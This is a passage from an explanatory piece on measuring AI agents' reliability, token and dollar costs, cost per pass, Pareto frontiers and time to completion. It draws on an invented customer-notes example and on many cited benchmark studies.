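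Retries can narrow the gap in deployment, but they use more compute and help only if something can identify the successful attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent five times and keep the repair that passes, so pass@5 is close to the success rate they will see. The notes company has no such check because it relies on the agent to remember the correct refund.

Consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time. Pass^k also falls quickly as k grows. An agent with a 99% chance of success per attempt has only a 37% chance of succeeding on all 100 attempts (pass^100), which would be a strange measure of whether it has the skill.

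Pass^k with a small k is a cautious basis for claiming that an agent has a skill, and *EnactToM* used pass^3 this way to guard against lucky passes. A zero on pass^3 doesn't show that an agent lacks the skill, since an agent with a 30% chance of passing each attempt will nearly always score zero on a task. Jarmak advises choosing a measure that counts failures much as they would count in the intended use. Evaluators can help by publishing the number of passes and runs for every task, so that readers can calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of runs.

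The counts for each task would help the notes company more than either summary. Its agent fails twenty of the tasks on every run. If those tasks have something in common, such as refunds split between two cards, the company can send those customers to a person, and the agent will pass 80% of the runs that remain. The company can't do this with the agent that has a 64% chance on every task, because that agent is equally likely to fail with any customer.

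## Counting the tokens, money and actions behind a pass

In the invented notes benchmark, the agent without notes passed 46% of its runs. Suppose the company now doubles that agent's token budget. The agent has room to read through a customer's past orders and payments until it finds traces of the agreement, and its pass rate rises to 61%. Suppose also that a run costs $1 at the normal budget and $2 at the doubled one:

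| Invented agent | Cost per run | Pass rate | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| With notes | $1 | 64% | $1.56 |
| Without notes | $1 | 46% | $2.17 |
| Without notes, doubled budget | $2 | 61% | $3.28 |

A three-point gap in pass rates is within the noise of a 100-task benchmark, so the company could not claim from pass rates alone that success on these tasks depends on notes. But the notes halve the price of a pass, which pass rates don't measure.

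The four-digit lock described earlier shows how spending can replace a skill. At one cent a try, opening it costs someone who doesn't know the code about $50 on average and someone who does one cent. Both always succeed, so the only evidence of who knew the code is how much each person spent.

Comparisons between methods have the same problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that if two systems had different or undisclosed budgets, nobody can tell whether an improvement came from a better method or from extra spending.

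### One budget for every agent

The simplest remedy is to give every agent the same limit, as in the equal-budget ablation described earlier. The result then depends, sometimes heavily, on where the limit is set.

In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) had agents build simulations of power converters from a written specification, starting from an empty template. An independent script checked each finished simulation. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, an open model called Flash-Next passed in 1 of 48 runs. With a limit of 230,000, it passed in 32 of 62.

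In 26 of the 48 runs, the model submitted the empty template unchanged because it used up its tokens before writing anything, so the first result doesn't show that it can't build converters. The researchers also ran a small control with a larger open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in which the task description still gave the limit as 115,000 tokens but the software allowed 230,000. That model passed all four runs, compared with one of eight on the same tasks under the lower limit, so the improvement seems to have come from the extra tokens, not from telling the model it had more.

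The lower limit was not unreasonable, since a commercial model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed all 12 of its runs under it using between 12% and 49% of the tokens it allowed. The limit therefore tested whether Flash-Next could build a converter as concisely as a stronger model. That may be worth knowing, but failing under the limit does not show that Flash-Next cannot build a converter.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to tell the agent how many tokens it has used, since a model has no access to this count unless the scaffold reports it. When Li and colleagues added a running count to every tool result, the share of runs that hit the limit fell from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16. The pass rate did not change significantly, but the energy used per solved task fell by about 40%, apparently because the agent more often stopped before reaching the limit.

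A run may also exceed its limits. The scaffold in *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of chip-design benchmarks, checks tokens, time and tool calls only between steps, so one long call can overshoot the budget before the next check. It is worth recording what each run used as well as its limits.

### Score as a curve

To avoid depending on one limit, an evaluator can test several and plot the score against the budget. If two agents' curves cross, neither agent is better at every budget.

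*Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems on 1,000 questions about company finances. One called a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, once per question. The other used the same model to plan, draft answers, check them and sometimes repair them. At 1,000 tokens, the single call answered 18% correctly and the elaborate system 0.1%, because planning left it too few tokens to answer. The elaborate system led by 24% to 20.6% at 1,500 tokens and by about 44% to 40% at 42,000, so a test at 1,000 tokens alone would have missed the benefit of planning and checking.

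The largest study of such curves for frontier models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for 12 models on seven benchmarks, though not every model attempted every benchmark. The main experiment covered six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. The team added existing data from two cybersecurity evaluations.

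All the models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a run's record grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the model could continue. The model could submit up to 999 answers. The feedback after each submission showed whether the answer was right in half of the runs, and only that the answer had been saved in the other half. Each model made five runs per task in each condition.

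The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that published evaluations typically use and the largest budget in the study. The last column divides this gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget, because the budget grew much more on some benchmarks than on others.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
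|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

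McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little headroom beyond their usual budgets, but for TerminalBench this is true only of the narrow range they tested. Its budget grew by just over a third, and scores rose about as much as one would expect if they were improving with budget nearly as fast as FrontierMath scores. Their analysis of the ends of the curves supports this, since all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit. All ten models tested on a set of 71 cybersecurity challenges were also still improving at their limit of 50 million tokens. These scores are lower bounds on what the models could do.

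On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. Evaluators can't assume that more tokens always help, or that a flat curve shows the limit of a model's ability. In this study, a second model ended a run if it judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. This rule ended at least 92% of the runs without feedback on every main benchmark except TerminalBench. The curves may have flattened because the agents stopped producing new answers under this scaffold, and a different scaffold might have prompted more.

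The gains also differed widely between models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread was nearly as large as the average gain, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 tasks.

### Which skills the extra tokens replaced

Any claim about what the tasks require depends on whether the model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing resubmission raised scores by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. With feedback, a model that can't tell which of its candidate answers is correct can try them in turn and see which one is marked correct. That makes the exam a fair test of an agent that will have a reliable checker in use, such as a programmer's test suite, but a poor test of whether a model knows the answers.

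Even without feedback, the curves gave credit if any submission was correct. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

The researchers also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. Counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded, the split raised the average from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it added less than three points. Newer models gained less from splitting, and a few did better with one long run. A token total is therefore an incomplete description of a budget, because ten short attempts and one long attempt reward different things. (The ten-run figures are a form of pass@10.)

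Newer models scored higher at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues distinguished three possible reasons: the newer models might solve more tasks, solve the same tasks more reliably, or solve them with fewer tokens. To rule out lucky successes, they counted a task as solvable by a model only if the model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more reliable on five. They used fewer output tokens on four, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

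Much of the progress between generations was therefore in using large budgets to solve harder tasks, which a test with a small fixed budget would miss. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve and comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range. This is expensive, but an evaluator doesn't need a separate set of runs for each point. If the log records when each run first succeeded, one set of long runs gives the score at every smaller budget. This works only if the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller limit, which may not be true if it can see how much of its budget is left.

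### The price of a pass

Failed runs cost money too, and any sensible price for a pass has to include them. If each run passes with probability p, there are on average (1 − p)/p failures for every pass. Li and colleagues use this to write the expected cost of a solved task as

cost per pass = (cost of a passing run) + ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a failing run)

With notes, the invented agent fails about 0.56 times per pass (0.36/0.64). At $1 a run, a pass costs $1.56. If passing and failing runs cost the same, the formula reduces to the cost of a run divided by p.

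The second term dominates when p is small. In the converter tasks at the lower limit, Flash-Next had 47 failures for its one pass, so a solved task cost about 70 hours of running time and 5.4 million output tokens. At the doubled limit, it cost 5.2 hours and 400,000 tokens. Doubling the budget made success more than 13 times cheaper because most of the earlier spending had bought nothing. (The first price is very uncertain, though, since a second lucky pass would have halved it.)

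A model that uses little energy per run can still use a lot per success. In the study, gpt-oss-120b used the least energy per run, but it passed only 8 of 111 attempts to repair faulty converter models. It used 215 kilojoules per successful repair, compared with about 96 for Flash-Next, which passed 73% of its attempts.

In the notes example, doubling the budget of the agent without notes raises its score from 46% to 61%, but also raises the average price of a pass from $2.17 to $3.28. Over 100 runs, the company spends another $100 and gets 15 more passes, so each extra pass costs $6.67. This marginal price is a better guide than the average to whether the larger budget is worth paying for.

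Cost per pass makes sense only if someone can recognise a failure and try again, and the retry might succeed. The notes company doesn't meet either condition. It has no way to check a refund, and its agent fails 20 of the 100 tasks every time. Those tasks account for $100 of the $500 the company spent on its 500 runs. Without them, a pass would cost $400/320, or $1.25.

Agents could use fewer tokens on failed runs by giving up sooner, but they are bad at judging when to do so. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, showed five models partly completed runs and asked how much more they would need to spend, or whether the task was now impossible. In every environment, the models underestimated this amount more often than they overestimated it. On failed runs, they were usually still predicting success after 60% of the budget had been used. Task success correlated only weakly with the quality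 of the estimates, at about 0.35. Stopping whenever a model declared a task impossible saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Two agents that solve tasks equally well could therefore have quite different costs per pass because one recognises earlier that a run will fail.

### Agents that nothing beats on both cost and score

A single price doesn't show that some users would pay more for a higher score. Evaluators can instead plot each agent's score against its cost and drop any agent that another beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. Economists call the remaining set the Pareto frontier. In the invented table, only the agent with notes is on the frontier, because it scores higher than the other two and costs no more than either.

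*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued early on that agent evaluations must control for cost. It ran each coding agent five times on the 164 short programming problems of HumanEval and plotted average accuracy against cost. It also joined the agents on the frontier with straight lines, because a user can split tasks between them. Suppose one agent scores 40% for $1 a task and another scores 60% for $3. A user who sends half of the tasks to each gets 50% for an average of $2, so a third agent that scores 45% for $2 is a worse choice than the mix, even though neither of the other agents beats it on both accuracy and cost.

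*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* applied the idea on a larger scale, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks at a total cost of about $40,000. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it for seven. A weak model can be on the frontier just by being cheap, so this does not make Gemini 2.0 Flash the most capable of the nine. On an average benchmark, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier, so most were a poor choice at any price.

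The scaffold affected cost as much as the model did. On a benchmark of website tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 to test and another cost $1,577, though their scores differed by two points. The version of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* published at a 2026 conference also reports that o4-mini matched GPT-5's 30% on a set of scientific programming tasks at about a fifth of the cost. An earlier version gave o4-mini 27%, which would still be good value.

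The study's best-known finding is that raising reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, often failed to improve accuracy. Across four models and various scaffolds and benchmarks, the higher setting produced equal or lower accuracy than the lower one in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. If extra reasoning made no difference, we would expect at least half of the comparisons to be equal or lower by chance, so the result is evidence of no consistent benefit rather than of harm.

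This doesn't necessarily conflict with the gains that McFadyen and colleagues found, because the two studies changed different things. In the leaderboard, "high" effort allowed the three Anthropic models only 4,096 reasoning tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 on every call and varied the total length of the run. Longer runs also gave the agent more chances to act, see the results and try again. The leaderboard's models were also older. Its result is a good reason to test the effort setting on each benchmark, but not to expect that larger budgets won't help.

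Whether an agent is on the frontier can also depend on whether the leaderboard measures dollars or tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one benchmark when measured in dollars and for three when measured in tokens. Dollar costs matter to buyers, but prices change quickly. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, which would have moved it on every dollar chart without any change in what it could do.

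Nolasque and colleagues counted each input token as 0.17 of an output token, the ratio of the two prices. Agent runs use much more input than output because the scaffold sends the whole history back to the model at every step. In a month of runs by Li and colleagues, 99% of the tokens were input, and the server had already processed and stored most of them. Only 6% of all tokens required new computation. It therefore makes sense to record input, stored input and output separately, along with the date of any prices.

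Low token and time use can also be a warning sign. In *GateTruth*, Llama 4 Maverick used almost no tokens or time and met none of its eight objectives, which suggests it gave up early instead of trying and failing. Averaging such runs with the others would understate the tokens and time that failed attempts use.

### How rarely papers report cost

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two reports whose scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points. The reports had used different scaffolds, one of which had since changed. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which score to cite.

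They then scored 12 well-known benchmark papers on how fully each described its evaluation. Eight introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena, OSWorld and GAIA, and four introduced older tests of single answers. None of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models. AgentBench came closest, giving an approximate number of model calls but no token counts or prices. On a scale from 0 to 1 covering five kinds of information, the agent papers averaged 0.38 and the other four averaged 0.66.

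This was a pilot with one auditor and only 12 papers, most of them several years old. It covered the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not the many later ones that report results on them. Some newer papers do better. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of video post-production, estimates that it costs about $7,477 to run every combination of model and scaffold three times on its 100 tasks. The estimate uses run logs and list prices, so other researchers can recalculate it when prices change.

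Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for input tokens, output tokens, tool calls, elapsed time and the cost in dollars at a stated rate. Most scaffolds already have this information, and the researchers released small patches that make two of them save it automatically after each run. They found omissions in the papers but no false statements, so automatic records would probably help more than stricter reviewers.

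### ARC-AGI-3 and the squared ratio

Some benchmarks build efficiency into the score. ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games mentioned earlier, charges for actions. The games come without instructions, and an agent has to discover both the rules and the goal. If people complete a level in h actions and the agent takes a, its score for the level is

S = (h/a)²

up to a maximum of 1.15. An agent that matches people scores 100%, one that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. ARC Prize Foundation squares the ratio because a plain one would still give half credit for taking twice as many actions.

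The value of h comes from tests in which ten members of the public played each game for the first time. Of those who completed the level, the foundation uses the upper-median performer, such as the third best of five. The cap prevents one level with an accidental two-move solution from outweighing the rest. (The foundation's printed formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but its explanation gives the maximum as 115%. An independent researcher's paper on an agent for these games, Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, also applies the cap after squaring.)

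Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, and the score for the game can't exceed the total weight of the completed levels. Suppose an agent completes the first two levels as efficiently as people, takes twice as many actions as people on the next two, earning 25% of the credit for each, and never completes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 32%. To save money, evaluators stop an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as people on a level, because completing the level would then earn only about 4% of the credit for it.

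The most serious objection is that the score doesn't count the planning an agent does between moves. Banwait lists this "zero-cost internal computation" among the features of the score that guided the design of an agent that writes and runs programs before committing to a move.

There are two good replies. An agent can search internally only after it has learned how the game works, and learning that takes moves, which the score counts. The foundation also plots each result against its cost in dollars, so readers can see who spent the most on thinking, although anyone who quotes only the score leaves that cost out. In the foundation's competition for open models, agents must finish the whole set within nine hours on a single graphics card. Banwait's agent scored 16.53 under those conditions, about 14 times the score of the first-stage winner.

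The number of moves can also depend on how the board is presented. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same opening level in several forms. With the board as a grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 moves without finishing. With a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 moves, and when it could also write programs, it needed 6. A person needs about 10. This was a single trial on one level, so the exact figures mean little, but a difference this large suggests that some apparent inefficiency comes from the presentation rather than poor reasoning.

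Results also depend heavily on the scaffold. The official leaderboard gives every model the same short prompt and no special scaffold. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the top model on the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. With a scaffold that researchers had built around a few of the public games, the same model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Banwait lists five systems built on commercial models, and by November four of them had reported scores above 95% on the public games. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps such scores off its official leaderboard because the public games are easier and developers can prepare for them.

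A combined score between the extremes is hard to interpret without the details. An agent that completed every level with 20% more moves than people would score about 70%, and so would one that matched people in seven games out of ten and completed no levels in the others. The first would have learned every game but used slightly too many moves, while the second would have failed to work out three of the games.

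### Should efficiency be part of the skill?

The lock example is a strong reason to include efficiency, since someone who didn't know the code could pass by guessing patiently if the test ignored the number of tries. Some other skills are almost entirely about efficiency. A researcher with unlimited computing power could run every experiment that came to mind, so the ability to choose good experiments mainly helps a researcher avoid running unnecessary ones.

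Including efficiency in the score itself is harder to defend, because the designer has to choose how heavily to penalize inefficiency, and a different choice could change the ranking. ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human moves to agent moves. An agent that completed every level with twice as many moves as people would therefore score 25% and rank below one that matched people on levels worth 40% of the weight and completed no others. With the plain ratio, the first agent would score 50% and rank higher. Neither ranking is wrong, but readers who care only about which agent can complete more games would want to know that the first one completed them all.

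The right budget also depends on who will use the agent. McFadyen and colleagues point out that scores at high budgets indicate what well-resourced attackers could do, and scores at low budgets what everyone else could do. A safety evaluator who lowered an agent's score because its break-in was expensive would understate the danger from a government that could easily afford it.

It seems best to combine success and resource use into one score only when the skill itself is using few resources, as with choosing experiments or learning a game in few moves. For memory, planning and most other skills, reporting the success rate alongside the budget preserves more information and lets readers decide how to weigh the two. The notes company could report that its agent passes 64% of runs at $1 per run with notes, and that without notes it passes 46% at $1 and 61% at $2.

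Even then, the company has to count the resource that its claim is about. An agent without notes could ask every returning customer to repeat what they had agreed. This would use almost no tokens and might raise its score to match that of the agent with notes, at a lower price per pass. Lin and colleagues distinguish an agent's internal budget, which it uses for its own computation, from its external budget, which its actions use up in the world. Customers' patience is part of the external budget, so the company should limit the number of questions as well as the tokens, and report both.

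## Measuring how long the agent takes

Two agents can have the same success rate and similar prices but take very different amounts of time. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed recent models on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use. GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort scored 89.6%, taking 101 seconds and costing 64 cents per task. Kimi K3, an open model, also scored 89.6% and cost 50 cents per task, but took 444 seconds. Whether the slower agent lacks a skill depends on what took the extra time.

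### Elapsed time, steps and human time

Elapsed time runs from when the agent receives its instruction to when it stops. It depends on the model, the servers that run it, and the software the agent operates.

Step counts don't depend on how fast the machines run, but evaluators count steps in different ways. An agent that clicks on a field, types a name and presses Enter has taken three actions, but it may have sent all three in one reply after looking at the screen once. When Aggarwal and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra look at the screen after every action, it took fewer actions per task (16.5 instead of 19.9) but more time (183 seconds instead of 127), and its score stayed the same.

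Published "time horizons" are based on how long tasks take people. An agent with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent might finish one of these tasks in ten minutes or take all day, so a longer horizon doesn't mean a faster agent.

How long a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of longer desktop tasks, grouped its tasks by how long a skilled user would need. Of the tasks that would take more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those under half an hour. The paper contrasts this with earlier work on software engineering by Kwa and colleagues, in which agents' success depended mainly on how long the tasks took people.

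### When slowness reveals a missing skill

An agent that lacks a skill may make up for it with extra attempts, which take time. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) describes how the agent GTA1 tried to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. Its planning model correctly decided to scroll through the list of search engines, but the model that turns plans into screen coordinates kept pointing at the tab bar. The agent got stuck in loops, the longest of which lasted 18 steps and 27 minutes. A faster server would have made the loop take less time, but the agent would still have clicked in the wrong place.

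An agent that thinks more can finish sooner. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low reasoning effort and scored 33.6%. At medium effort it generated more than twice as many tokens but took 268 seconds per task and scored 57.6%. Aggarwal and colleagues found that at low effort the model kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

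### When slowness comes from servers and tools

Other delays are unrelated to the agent's skill. OSWorld's standard software waits two seconds after every action, which accounts for most of the 2.5 to 2.8 seconds before the agent sees the next screenshot. Server speed also varies from day to day. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran four models twice on the same tasks with the same software. The average number of actions in successful runs changed by at most 0.4, but the average time changed by up to 11 seconds. They therefore base their efficiency claims on the number of actions.

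It helps to record the agent's time and the environment's time separately, as Aggarwal and colleagues do. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a study of when agents should look at the screen, similarly subtracts the time spent in model calls to measure how much of the remaining time was spent waiting.

However, an evaluator can't just subtract a delay from an agent's total time to estimate how fast the agent would be without it. Aggarwal and colleagues built a system that returns screenshots within 28 milliseconds. For GPT-6 Astra at low effort, this cut the environment's processing time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but the total time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0. Screenshots now arrived before programs had reacted. For example, after opening a "Save As" window, the agent received a screenshot that didn't show the window yet and had to request another.

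A more direct way to separate skill from speed is to run the same tasks twice, once with the environment paused while the model thinks and once with it running. *Roboclock* (2026) does this with robot tasks that depend on timing. On the easy tasks, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 18.2% of runs with the environment paused and 8.2% when its real response time counted. The ten-point difference is due to delay, but the model failed more than 80% of the runs even with the environment paused.

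Fast responses do not guarantee success either. In *Realtime-Bench* (2026), where the clock keeps running while the agent works, Jev-1.13.0 responds in under a second but has a pass^3 of 8%, compared with 36% for GPT-6 Astra.

Many benchmarks don't specify what happens to the task while the agent is thinking, according to *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026). MiniWoB++, an early set of browser tasks, reduced the reward as time passed, but most papers that used it removed the penalty.

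### Comparing an agent's steps with a person's

Evaluators can measure wasted steps only if they know how many a task requires. Abhyankar and colleagues therefore wrote a short sequence of steps for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Most tasks come with a source that explains the procedure, such as a forum answer, which the team translated into mouse and keyboard actions. When a task had no clear source, they worked out the steps themselves. Two computer science students checked each other's sequences, and the team then performed every sequence in OSWorld to confirm that it passed.

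Each task has one sequence of single actions and another that groups the actions a user could carry out from the same screenshot. Tasks in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, for instance, average 13.2 single actions but 4.5 groups. Both sequences use the fewest steps people could find with ordinary use of the software, so an agent that wrote a script could sometimes take fewer.

The paper's versions disagree about how many steps leading agents take. One gives 1.4 to 2.7 times as many as necessary, and another gives 2.7 to 4.3 times. The second range doesn't appear to be a direct count of steps. It matches the best agent's success rate of 41.4% divided by its two efficiency scores, 15.6% for single actions and 9.6% for groups. The efficiency score is

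WES = (1/n) Σ rᵢ(hᵢ/aᵢ) × (1 − f/S)

Here n is the number of tasks, rᵢ is 1 if the agent passed task i and 0 if it failed, hᵢ and aᵢ are the numbers of steps the person and the agent took, f is the average number of steps in failed runs, and S is the step limit. Suppose an agent passes 40% of tasks, taking exactly as many steps as the person, and uses half of the step limit when it fails. Its score is 0.40 × 0.5, or 20%. Dividing the 40% pass rate by the 20% score suggests that the agent takes twice as many steps as necessary, although it wasted none on the tasks it passed.

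The 16 agents in the study are also well behind current ones, since they used models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-6 Astra at low effort scores about 91% on the 50-task set and sends an average of 5.9 groups of actions per task. The human sequences average between 2.0 and 4.5 groups, depending on the application. The newest agents may therefore be fairly close to people in the number of steps they take, although the two sets of tasks differ.

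*ComponentBench* makes the comparison with simpler tasks. Each of its 2,910 tasks involves one part of a web page, such as a date picker or a slider. A person did every task twice, and the shorter attempt became the reference, with an average of 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds. The agents had a limit of 20 steps. Guan and colleagues report how many tasks each agent passed within that limit and how many it passed within the person's number of steps. They also compare times on the tasks that each agent solved. These are the results for agents that saw only a picture of the page and clicked by coordinates:

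| Model | Passed | Passed within human steps | Agent's mean time | Person's mean time, same tasks | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 65.0% | 27.6 s | 4.3 s | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 48.1% | 23.0 s | 4.2 s | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1% | 60.2% | 14.2 s | 3.6 s | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 47.3% | 15.8 s | 3.1 s | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5% | 29.3% | 26.8 s | 2.9 s | 9.3 |
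| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% | 19.0% | 71.8 s | 3.3 s | 21.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 12.6% | 9.0% | 15.5 s | 2.4 s | 6.5 |

GPT-5.4 passed more tasks overall than GPT-5.4 mini, but far fewer within the number of steps a human takes. This doesn't make GPT-5.4 less skilled, because an agent may use an extra step to check its work.

Guan and colleagues also tested other ways of presenting the page, such as numbering its buttons. They report that even the fastest configuration, measured by average seconds, took 3.7 times as long as the person, though another had a slightly lower ratio of 3.6. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted only a harder set of 912 tasks. It passed 65.4% of them, or 34.1% when counting only passes within the human number of steps, and took 9.5 times as long as the person.

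Most of GPT-5.4 mini's extra time seems to come from slow actions rather than unnecessary ones. On a sample of 278 tasks, it took 1.27 times as many actions as people on the tasks it solved, while its time ratio on the full set was 3.9. Each of its actions therefore took roughly three times as long as a person's. GPT-5 mini took about three times as many actions as people, so its slowness is better evidence of difficulty with the tasks. Three people who did the sample tasks differed by only about 5%, so the person used as the reference was not unusually efficient.

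### OSExpert and the speed of failing

*OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with experts who had practised the tasks beforehand. The 113 tasks use programs such as the image editor GIMP and the data visualisation tool Tableau. The experts averaged 11 to 48 seconds per task, depending on the type of task. The five existing agents included OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview, Qwen-3-VL-8B, and Agent-S3 with GPT-5. The paper reports that these agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as the experts, although the ratios in its results range from about 3 to 71.

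These averages include failed runs, and no existing agent passed more than 10% of any type of task. The comparison is therefore mostly between the time experts took to complete tasks and the time agents spent on failed attempts. That is useful to someone who has to wait for the agent, but it doesn't show how fast agents work on tasks they can do.

The same problem affects the paper's new agent, which averaged 28 to 41 seconds and passed 25–37% of tasks, depending on the type. It explores each program in advance and records what it couldn't do, so it can stop early when a task calls for one of those functions. Without this check, it averaged 61 to 91 seconds. Stopping early is sensible, but much of the apparent speed comes from giving up sooner, and an agent that refused every task immediately would have the lowest average time.

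### Why average times mislead

Averaging only the passes causes a different error. Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 100 invented tasks. A passes 50 easy ones in 5 minutes each. B passes the same 50 in 4 minutes each, and also passes 30 hard ones in 20 minutes each. A's average time per pass is 5 minutes, and B's is

(50 × 4 + 30 × 20)/80 = 10 minutes

B looks half as fast as A, although it was faster on every task they both passed. Its average time is higher only because it also solved tasks that A could not.

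Similarly, in the *ComponentBench* results, GPT-5.4 took longer than UI-TARS on average (23.0 seconds compared with 15.5) but was faster relative to the person's time on the same tasks. UI-TARS passed only an eighth of the tasks, mostly quick ones. The person averaged 2.4 seconds on those tasks and 4.2 seconds on the ones GPT-5.4 passed.

One could compare agents only on the tasks they all passed, but this can leave very few tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues used this method to compare different reasoning efforts on 52 tasks from *OSWorld 2.0*. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed only 5 tasks at every effort it was tested at, GPT-6 Astra passed 13, and Kimi K3 passed none. The method also discards the hard tasks that only the better agent can do, such as the 30 that B passed.

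### Passes by each deadline

A better method is to choose a deadline t and calculate

F(t) = (runs that passed within time t)/(all runs)

Plotting F(t) for every deadline gives a curve that includes both speed and success. With a time limit of 30 minutes, the two invented agents would have these results:

| Deadline | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0% | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 50% | 50% |
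| 20 minutes | 50% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 80% |

At every point in time, B has passed at least as large a share of its runs as A. An evaluator who wants a single typical time can use the time by which half of all runs have passed, which is 4 minutes for B and 5 for A. If fewer than half pass before the limit, that time is unknown.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, recommend publishing such curves along with the hardware and computing limits. For buttons or messages that appear only briefly, they also propose a measure that doesn't depend on the machine's speed. If the agent has R chances to see and use a button before it disappears, and uses it on the r-th chance, its score is (R − r + 1)/R. An agent that acts on the second of four chances scores 0.75, and one that misses every chance scores zero.

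If the harness stops an agent at a 30-minute time limit, the evaluator knows only that the agent had not passed by then. Recording 30 minutes as its finishing time would make it look faster than it was, and assuming that it could never have passed would be equally wrong. The run should count as unfinished, so it stays in the total at every deadline up to 30 minutes, where the curve ends. A run in which the agent submits a wrong answer and stops also stays in the total, but more time would not have helped it.

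Dropping the failed runs would bring back the averaging error, because an agent could improve its average by failing the tasks that take it longest. It would also leave out many of the longest waits, even though customers have to wait through failed runs too. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* that two small models took about 2.5 and 2.8 times as many steps in failed runs as in successful ones, partly because the agents repeated actions that had no effect.

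### The notes agent against the clock

Suppose the company in the invented notes example now looks at when its agent's passes happened:

| Invented agent | Passed within 15 minutes | Passed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| With notes | 55% | 64% |
| Without notes, doubled token budget | 20% | 61% |

The final scores differ by 3 points, but the scores at 15 minutes differ by 35, far more than chance could plausibly explain with 100 tasks. Without notes, the agent usually finds the agreed refund, but two-thirds of its passes come after the deadline. If customers leave the chat after 15 minutes, the notes help much more than a reader would conclude from the final scores. The company should base the deadline on how long its customers wait and set it before seeing the results, since a different deadline could make the gap look much larger or smaller.

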